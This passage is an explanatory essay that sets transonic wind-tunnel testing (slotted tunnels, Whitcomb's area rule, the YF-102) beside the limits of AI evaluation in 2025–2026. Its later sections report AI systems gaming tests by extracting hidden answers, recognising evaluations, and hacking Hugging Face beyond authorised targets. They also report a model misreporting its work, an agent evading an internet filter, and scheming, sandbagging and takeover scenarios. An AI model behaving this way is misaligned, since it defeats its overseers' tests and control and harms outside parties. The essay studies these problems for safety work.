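| Ten slots | 0.97 | Where the stream left the test section |

Wright and Ward then compared the pressures on the body with those on the same body in the 8-foot tunnel, where it filled only 0.13 percent of the area. At the body's midpoint, the two sets of pressures agreed reasonably well over almost the whole range. Along its length, the pressures were somewhat distorted, which they attributed to the body's large size.

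The slotted tunnel could also run faster than sound, which Wright's theory did not cover. With no model in the tunnel, adding power took the airstream smoothly past Mach 1 to about Mach 1.1. Air has to spread out to go faster than sound, which normally takes a specially shaped nozzle for each speed. In the slotted tunnel, the air could spread into the slots, and the operator set the Mach number by adjusting the power. Corneliussen notes that the first version of the report, from 1948, included a paragraph saying that the reasons were not understood, and that the NACA dropped it from the 1955 edition.

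### From 12 inches to 16 feet

Stack wanted slots in Langley's 16-foot tunnel almost at once. Becker thought this premature and proposed a 50-foot-long solid nozzle in which the air sped up gradually from Mach 1 to 1.3, so that engineers could change the test speed by moving the model along it. The scheme was cheap, but it could not have covered speeds between about Mach 0.95 and 1.10.

Ferri had a more basic objection. He accepted that slots would reduce the walls' effect, but thought they were physically unlikely to remove it at Mach 1 unless the model was very small. He worried that the NACA would embarrass itself by claiming otherwise. He raised this objection at a committee meeting in September 1947, but so politely and in such poor English that the minutes do not mention it.

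Stack went ahead, and soon added the 8-foot tunnel to his plans. Its first slots were plain rectangles and worked well up to Mach 1. Above that the flow was very uneven. At a nominal Mach 1.09, the speed along the centre line varied between Mach 1.0 and 1.16. Staff who had to enter the chamber around the slots wore diving suits to protect them from the noise and heat.

After months of reshaping the slots, the engineers obtained smooth airflow at speeds up to about Mach 1.14 (Wright, Ritchie and Pearson, 1958, *Characteristics of the Langley 8-Foot Transonic Tunnel with Slotted Test Section*). The 8-foot tunnel began research in October 1950, and the 16-foot tunnel followed in December.

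Ferri was largely right. The solid strips between the slots still reflected shock waves onto the model at low supersonic speeds. Wright and colleagues found that these reflections changed the drag of one slender body only slightly, especially if they mounted it off the centre line, because the reflections did not focus there. But tests on a wider range of models gave such doubtful results between Mach 0.98 and 1.05 that the staff of the 16-foot tunnel usually skipped that range, according to Becker.

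Stack had therefore promised too much. Becker nevertheless conceded that Stack's haste had been worthwhile, because the engineers could solve the problems of a large slotted tunnel only by building one. The risk was also smaller than the NACA later suggested. If the slots had failed, the engineers could have covered them and gone back to testing small models.

### The area rule

The tunnel was ready just as aircraft companies needed it. According to Wallace's *The Whitcomb Area Rule*, the Air Force and Navy wanted supersonic aircraft at the end of the 1940s, but preliminary model tests indicated that even the industry's best designs would not reach supersonic speed because their drag near Mach 1 was too high for the available jet engines.

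Richard Whitcomb, who had helped develop the 8-foot tunnel's slots, used the tunnel to find out where that drag came from. Engineers had usually estimated an aircraft's drag by adding the drag of the wing, fuselage and tail. Near Mach 1, the actual drag was much higher than this sum.

The explanation is the same link between an airstream's speed and its width that makes wind tunnels choke. At Mach 0.5, air that speeds up by 5 percent needs nearly 4 percent less room, but at Mach 0.98 it needs only 0.2 percent less. Near the speed of sound, the streams of air around an aircraft therefore behave almost like pipes of fixed width. When the wing pushes one stream aside, that stream pushes the next, and the disturbance spreads a long way with little loss. From a distance, the disturbance depends mainly on the aircraft's total cross-section at each point along its length, and little on whether the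 wing or the fuselage did the pushing.

Whitcomb's area rule, which he set out in 1952, is that near Mach 1 an aircraft's drag rise is about the same as that of a simple round body with the same total cross-section at each point. Wallace Hayes, at the California Institute of Technology, had reached an equivalent result in theoretical work from 1947, but Whitcomb found it independently from his tests. For a slender body in a supersonic stream, the drag due to shock waves is

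drag = −(ρV²/4π) ∫∫ S″(x₁) S″(x₂) ln|x₁ − x₂| dx₁ dx₂

Here S is the cross-section at a distance x from the nose, and S″ measures how abruptly it swells and shrinks. A wing attached to a plain tube makes S rise and fall suddenly, so the drag is high. A designer can smooth the curve by narrowing the fuselage where the wing joins it. Lengthening the body also reduces drag. For the best possible shape with pointed ends, the drag is proportional to (greatest cross-section / length)², so making the body 20 percent longer cuts the drag by about 31 percent.

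### The YF-102 before and after

Convair's YF-102, the prototype of a delta-winged interceptor, was slower than expected because it was designed without the area rule. According to *Area Rule and Transonic Flight*, its designers had chosen an engine they expected to take it to about Mach 1.2. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Richard Whitcomb’s Triple Play* reports that it could not exceed Mach 0.98 even with the afterburner lit.

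Convair had evidence of the fault and its remedy before the prototype first flew, but too late to change the prototypes. NASA records that the company brought a modified model to Langley in May 1953, and that wind tunnel tests showed a substantial reduction in drag. The prototype did not fly until that October. These dates cast doubt on accounts that Whitcomb's rule helped Convair only after these flights had baffled the company.

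| | YF-102 | YF-102A |
|---|---|---|
| Fuselage | No waist | Longer, narrower at the wing, with fairings at the tail |
| Engine | J57-P-11 | J57-P-23, lighter and more powerful |
| Top speed in level flight | Mach 0.98 | Mach 1.22 |
| The same, above 36,000 feet | 647 mph | 805 mph |

The redesigned aircraft first flew in December 1954. The Kaiserslautern American, a newspaper for the American military community in Germany, reports that it easily passed Mach 1 in level flight on its second outing and reached Mach 1.22 a week later.

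The area rule probably does not account for all of the extra 25 percent. A post on the aviation forum Secret Projects points out that Convair also fitted the new, lighter engine and removed structure that was no longer needed to support it. At the same height and with the same drag coefficient, flying at Mach 1.22 takes 55 percent more thrust than flying at Mach 0.98. Some of that thrust would have come from the new engine, and some from the higher pressure in the intake at supersonic speed. The model tests are better evidence for the rule because they compared the shapes without an engine.

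Duddy, in *Flashback*, credits the area rule for the better performance of the F-106, Convair's successor to the F-102, but the F-106 also had a much more powerful engine, which may account for some of the improvement. As engines improved, designers had less need for a narrow waist. An engineer quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *Why Don’t Today’s Fighters Have Narrow Waists?* says that modern fighters such as the F-35 have enough thrust to "bulldoze through" the drag rise.

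### What theory still could not do

Nine days after Yeager's flight, Corneliussen writes, Dryden told the NACA's main committee that he saw no limit to how fast aircraft could eventually fly. Calculating the flow around an aircraft near Mach 1 took much longer. The simple equation behind the Prandtl-Glauert correction fails there, because its first term shrinks to nothing. A better approximation for thin wings, with the disturbance φ measured relative to the flight speed, is

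(1 − M² − 2.4M² ∂φ/∂x) ∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² = 0

The bracket now depends on φ, the quantity the engineer is trying to find. The bracket is positive where the air is subsonic and negative where it is supersonic, and the two cases need different solution methods. The engineer doesn't know where the boundary between the subsonic and supersonic regions lies until the equation is solved.

In 1948 Gottfried Guderley and Hideo Yoshihara calculated the flow past a wedge at exactly Mach 1, and Langley's tests agreed well with their answer. Walter Vincenti and Cleo Wagoner at Ames then extended the wedge solution to low supersonic speeds. Becker valued these results as a check on the new tunnels, but a wedge is not a practical wing shape. Other theorists found rules for predicting how a thin wing would behave from measurements on a similar one, so wind tunnel or flight tests were still needed.

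Whitcomb's later work shows how much designers still relied on experiment. In the mid-1960s he developed the supercritical aerofoil, whose flattened upper surface weakens the shock wave and delays the drag rise. He reasoned, guessed and reshaped models, using the wind tunnel, in Becker's words, "in effect as a computer".

Around 1970 Earll Murman and Julian Cole, working at Boeing, found a practical way to solve the equation on a computer. Their program checked at each point whether the air was subsonic or supersonic. At a subsonic point it used values from both upstream and downstream, and at a supersonic point only from upstream, because disturbances there cannot travel upstream. Repeating the calculation many times made the shock wave appear in the right area without anyone specifying its position. The method left out friction, so it could not predict when the shock would separate the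 boundary layer and cause a shock stall.

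## Where tests of AI systems run out, 2025 and 2026

By the mid-1950s, engineers could test a scale model of a whole aircraft at almost any speed it was likely to reach. In 2025 and 2026, the companies building the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, had no equivalent. These systems learn from huge amounts of text and other data, and nobody specifies each of their abilities in advance. A company finds out what a new model can do by testing it, and by 2026 some models had outgrown the tests. (A "model" in this section is the AI program itself, unless the text refers to a wind tunnel.)

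### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. To measure ability, testers give the model questions with known answers, or practical tasks such as fixing a faulty program, and count its successes. To measure safety, they often write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, score the replies, and compare the results with those of earlier models or with a fixed threshold. Companies summarise the results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model.

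Outside organisations also test some models, if the company allows it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided access to the finished model and its raw chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it answers, among other things. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account of the work before publication. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

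Most evaluations report a percentage, which becomes uninformative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that became too easy for newer models. Researchers then wrote a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 44.7 percent with Google's Gemini 3.1. Nobody can say how much harder the new exam is, so scores on the two exams can't be compared directly.

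METR gets around this by measuring difficulty in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which takes at least one to two weeks:

1. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages their successful times, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable ones.
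2. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks.
3. The model attempts each of the main tasks six times, or about 1,000 runs in all.
4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a loophole.
5. METR fits a curve to the results.

The curve can be written as

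chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon about 70 minutes, which makes b about 0.6. By this curve, it would complete about 70 percent of three-hour tasks and 37 percent of 30-hour tasks.

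A 12-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. It applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At those ratios, 12 hours of programming corresponds to 7 to 18 minutes of screen work.

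### Too few long tasks

METR's measurements became less precise as models approached the longest tasks in its suite. The table combines Metavert's figures with METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.4 | 4 |
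| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 | 11 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 60.6 hours, although the suite had no task longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR thought it could still use the suite to tell when a much more capable model was ahead, but stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours.

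Five tasks can establish little. Running each task six times helps less than it seems to, because a model tends to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. If each task therefore counts as a single pass or fail, and the model's true success rate on such tasks is 50 percent, then 94 percent of the time it would pass between one and four of the five. With b at 0.6, passing one of five 16-hour tasks implies a horizon of under two hours, and passing four implies about 160 hours. METR's actual estimates are much tighter because they also use the shorter tasks, but that makes them depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

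The 16-hour warning applies to METR's older suite, which METR extended in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

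Adding longer tasks solves the problem only temporarily. In a January update of the measure, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for its original trend. At that pace, a suite with tasks eight times longer would last about 19 months, or less if progress is speeding up. Someone also has to establish how long each task takes a person, and a 128-hour task would occupy a contractor for more than three working weeks per attempt.

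This limit resembles the shortage of power in Langley's 8-foot tunnel, where most tests stopped at about Mach 0.75 until the NACA installed a larger motor. In both cases the remedy is more of the same equipment. The comparison is loose because the tunnel's data were sound up to the highest speed the motor could produce, whereas METR's measurements become imprecise at task lengths well short of its longest task.

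### Scores that depend on the method

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the older suite but could not settle on a figure, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

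| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 | Not given |

Each choice has a fault. Counting the runs as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

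METR thinks cheating rates depend partly on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions, so the model might have cheated more or less, and scored differently, under other instructions.

In a study of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. For Opus 4.6, that could mean a 50 percent horizon of about 8 hours instead of 12, and an 80 percent horizon of more than two hours instead of 70 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

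The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog analysis that used some AI-generated code, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a given model can do, much as the transonic bump gave more reliable trends than absolute values.

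The wind tunnel problem closest to cheating on AI tests is blockage, in which air passed the model aircraft faster than the instruments indicated. Engineers could correct for modest blockage because they could use theory to work out the direction and approximate size of the error. The comparison is loose because AI testers have no such formula for cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result may also be misleading because the model responds to signs that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, and includes a warning that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but gave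 no figure for how often this occurred, so readers cannot tell how much it affected the results.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since training could have taught them to avoid detection. It added that ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

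OpenAI tested whether its models, when given a difficult or impossible task, go beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none of the cases. The simplest explanation is that Astra respects limits better, as OpenAI claims, but a model that behaved well only when it recognised the test would also score zero.

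Outside testers gained more access in late 2026, though companies still decided how much. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. This access may help METR check behaviour that tests cannot reveal, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

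Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that if an AI model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is in a test, all its answers reflect that strategy. More tests then cannot reveal more than the strategy allows. The best comparison is a choked wind tunnel, where a bigger motor could not speed up the air ahead of the aircraft model.

The comparison is loose in two ways. Engineers could see when a tunnel had choked and calculate beforehand when it would, but testers have no comparable way to tell that an AI model has recognised a test. Choking also depends on the tunnel and the size of the aircraft model, and using a smaller one postpones it. Test recognition depends on what a particular AI model has learned, so it may change with each new version.

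### What a clean result can prove

Kaur's paper concerns red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. It sets out three conditions for inferring how a model will behave in use from how it behaved in a test:

- **Statistical sufficiency:** the test has enough trials to separate a real difference from chance.
- **Distributional validity:** the test inputs represent what the model will meet in use.
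- **Structural generalization:** the model passes because it has a general safety property, not because it has learned to pass tests like these.

Only the first condition reduces to arithmetic. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some rate p or at half that rate, and testers try n prompts and see no harm. This clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

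The next table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, starting from even odds.

| Higher harm rate | Chance that the higher rate is true after a clean result | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 460,000 |

A test that finds no harm is therefore strong evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur checked eight existing test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

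Better testers can help more than bigger tests. Kaur imagines a red team that would break a risky model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. A single failed attempt by that team cuts the odds that the model is risky ninefold, while the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. If a team broke both kinds of model equally often, its failures would provide no evidence. But nobody can measure these rates without models already known to be risky or safe.

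Failures of the second and third conditions contribute to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evaluation gap, the difference between models' performance in pre-release tests and in use. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, an older model, puts the success rate on three-hour tasks at about 70 percent. OpenAI's rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for some kinds of programming.

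Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks and forecasts based on them badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The direction of this claim is convincing, because METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, while real work is messier. But METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how long the work would take in its own setting. A three-hour job for someone who knows the project might take a newcomer all day, so part of the apparent gap comes from how the hours are measured.

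### Tests that reached outside systems

Some tests in 2026 affected real systems outside the test. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI designed a test of whether agents stay within an authorised target. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents that year.

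Testing the P-38 model put the NACA's wind tunnel at risk, and test pilots died in dives. These risks fell mostly on the people and organisations doing the testing, although Virden's aircraft crashed into a house. By contrast, Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's evaluation.

The danger also makes it harder to close the evaluation gap. A test of hacking ability is most realistic when the model can reach real networks, and a mistake can then harm other people. Testers can reduce that risk by building an isolated copy of a network, but differences between the copy and a real network may help the model recognise the test.

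## Judging AI systems beyond the tested range

When a test can't reproduce the conditions that matter, a developer has to infer how an AI model will behave in those conditions from how it behaved in safer ones. This is hardest for models more capable than any that exist. Some researchers think methods for keeping such a model safe will have to work on the first attempt, because nobody could recover from a failure. Others expect to learn what they need from a series of slightly weaker models.

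### The first critical attempt

The best-known advocates of the first view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. They argued for it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*.

Their subject is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After that point, it could do both. Developers can test their alignment methods only before that point, but the methods must work after it, when developers could not correct a mistake.

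Yudkowsky and Soares compare judging an AI system beyond its tested range to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country after watching him play dictator of a town. The townspeople could still overpower Bob, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers might test an AI by tricking it into thinking it could take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this tests the wrong AI, because one that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would recognise a real opportunity. Developers might also learn to predict an AI's behaviour from its internal workings, but they would need a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not check that theory in advance.

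Yudkowsky and Soares give Newtonian mechanics as an example of a theory that fails outside its tested range. It made excellent predictions for two centuries but would badly misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Warning signs included a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory could not explain. The Prandtl-Glauert correction is a closer parallel to the dives, because it predicted rising lift at speeds where lift collapsed.

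They accept that engineers with reliable tools and strong theories sometimes succeed the first time, as with some space probes. They think AI research has neither. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he did not consider any of the difficulties impossible for human science to solve, given a hundred years.

### Small steps

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied to the book in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He objects mainly to the book's sharp line between Before and After. He argues that AI abilities have grown quickly but continuously, that different skills pass the human level at different times, and that people use each generation of AI to strengthen their defences and to study the next.

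Barak extends the story of Bob by arguing that developers will have many Bobs, who will start with an intern's work, move on to a senior employee's, and perhaps later run a real town. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks this is very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures that researchers can study.

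Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards gradually, along with their models.

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them". However gradually an AI's abilities grow, there must be a first time that it really could take over, and developers will not have seen how it behaves in that situation.

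Another participant in the discussion raised a more specific objection. AIs above some level of ability might reliably hide their intentions, but be able to take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only AIs below the first level, but their methods would have to work up to the second.

Barak conceded that AI models could do unlimited damage if they became deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once. He also conceded that people might explain away the earlier failures, in which case humanity would have had many chances and missed them all.

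Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OceanGate in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*. The company, which took passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, fired an employee who refused to approve crewed tests until someone had scanned the submersible's hull for flaws. Passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent in 2022. The company kept diving, and the hull imploded in 2023.

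In an essay discussed in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the AI company Mechanize objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. This is partly fair, because if an AI would misbehave only when it could win, its good behaviour today is no evidence against their view. But researchers can already study one of their claims, that models behave differently when they recognise a test. A participant in Barak's discussion also said their expectations would change if models almost never lied, wrongly refused a request or deleted a user's files.

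The argument about the first critical attempt describes the problem convincingly, but it does not show that failure is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate that its probability is above 98 percent. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

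The chance that a more capable model will be safe depends heavily on how many of the developer's safeguards must still work on it. Suppose there are five, each with an 80 percent chance of still working. If the model is safe only when all five work, the chance of success is 33 percent. If any one of them is enough, it is 99.97 percent. Both figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. That could be false if the model recognised tests, because developers might have approved all five based on the same misleading results.

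### The size of a step

Barak's case also depends on how much changes between one model and the next. If ability doubles at a steady rate, then

increase between models = 2^(time between models / doubling time)

He assumes the length of task AI can complete grows roughly fourfold each year, or doubles every six months. Models released four months apart would then differ by a factor of 1.6. If the doubling time fell to three months, they would differ by a factor of 2.5.

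METR's estimates suggest that a single step can already be this large. The 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.4 times that of Claude Opus 4.5, though this step was much smaller than the uncertainty in measuring Opus 4.6. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI said it expected further jumps in ability at least as large over the next few years.

Barak points out that researchers can study which alignment methods keep working as models grow. He doubts that a method would work one day and fail completely after one more short training run, as happens in the book's fictional story. He accepts that superintelligence might need a completely different approach from today's models. He takes this as a reason to expect superintelligence to arrive later, but it would also make lessons from today's models less useful.

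### Safety cases

A developer who wants to release a model despite these uncertainties can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used safety cases. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

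According to the argument, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (a working knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm by scheming. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. This is an inability argument, since it does not depend on the model's goals being good.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument as outside reviewers. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for its clear structure and for publishing its tests, but found serious gaps:

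- The case did not define "severe harm", or state whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory.
- It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked stealth and awareness on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use.
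- DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. Two software failures caused severe harm although nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

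The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, but they show that someone with the right access can do enormous damage through a single authorised change.

The reviewers looked for reasons to think the system unsafe, to guard against the developer's bias. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. The case's gaps matter less if it was research, but another company could not safely copy it as a basis for a release.

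Inability arguments also stop holding once models gain the missing capability. The reviewers pointed out that developers are working to improve models' situational awareness because it makes models more useful. They recommended that a safety case include the observations that would make it invalid. These would work like the P-51D's Mach limit, which marked for pilots where the evidence for safe flight stopped.

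*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why aviation's methods do not transfer directly to AI. Traditional safety cases rely on a fixed design, clear boundaries and known ways of failing. But developers discover an AI model's abilities after training it, and a supplier may change the model without its users knowing.

Lee and colleagues describe mature aviation. Lockheed had none of these advantages with the P-38, whose dangerous failure was unknown when the Army ordered it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) nevertheless thinks AI developers should use more methods from established safety industries, and applies them to a sample case about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction.

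### Margins and staged access

Developers leave a safety margin by setting an alert threshold below the level of ability they consider dangerous. The margin has to cover the progress models make before the next test. Google DeepMind, for example, assumes that if a model stays below the threshold, models the company develops before the next test will too.

The margin also has to cover improvements to the same model. Developers can refine a model after its main training, and Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of the gains comes from this refinement and from letting models use more computing power for each answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at only 25 percent for explaining how it allowed for such improvements.

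The table shows how quickly a margin could disappear. It assumes that a time horizon can measure the dangerous ability and that horizons double every 196 days, as in METR's original trend.

| Alert threshold, as a share of the dangerous level | Months to reach the dangerous level | Months left if better tools double the model's ability at once |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 6 | 0 |
| One-quarter | 13 | 6 |
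| One-eighth | 19 | 13 |

Measurement error reduces the margin further. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was five times its central estimate, so a threshold set at one-quarter of the dangerous level might be too high.

People can also see a safety margin where there is none. On flights before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the space shuttle's rocket boosters. Managers claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth that would cause a failure, but the seals were not supposed to erode at all. OECD's article on the disaster applies the lesson to AI, where a company could likewise mistake a near miss for proof of a safety margin.

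Staged access limits how many people a mistake can affect, because the developer gives a model to a small group first. Suppose a model causes a certain harm once in 100,000 uses. A thousand people using it 20 times a day would have a 63 percent chance of encountering that harm within five days, and a 95 percent chance within 15. If the developer immediately released the model to 100 million people who used it as often, the harm would occur about 20,000 times on the first day.

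This works well for accidents in ordinary use but poorly for deliberate misuse, because the first users are probably more trustworthy than the rest. It also would not expose a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

A company can withdraw a released model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, lists the reversibility of a release and planned increases in model size among the factors that affect when to test.

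Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies also released new models when tests could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological weapons. The companies added safeguards for this reason.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar".

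This supports Barak's view in one respect. The company noticed that the new model was worse than the previous one, GPT-6 Astra, and held the new model back. Astra had never exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's hacking test, so good behaviour in one generation did not guarantee it in the next.

OpenAI caught a model that misbehaved openly, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about one that would behave well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. If the new training rewards good results on the same tests, OpenAI will find it harder to tell whether the model has become more honest or only better at passing them.

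Withholding a release also does not protect anyone from what a model does inside the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got round an internet filter and contacted a public chatbot. The company added monitoring meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

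Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. A pause eases the dilemma only if researchers use the time to collect evidence they could not otherwise get. The X-1 team paused at about Mach 0.92 for a similarly clear purpose, to fit a faster stabiliser motor.

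### Comparing AI with the aircraft

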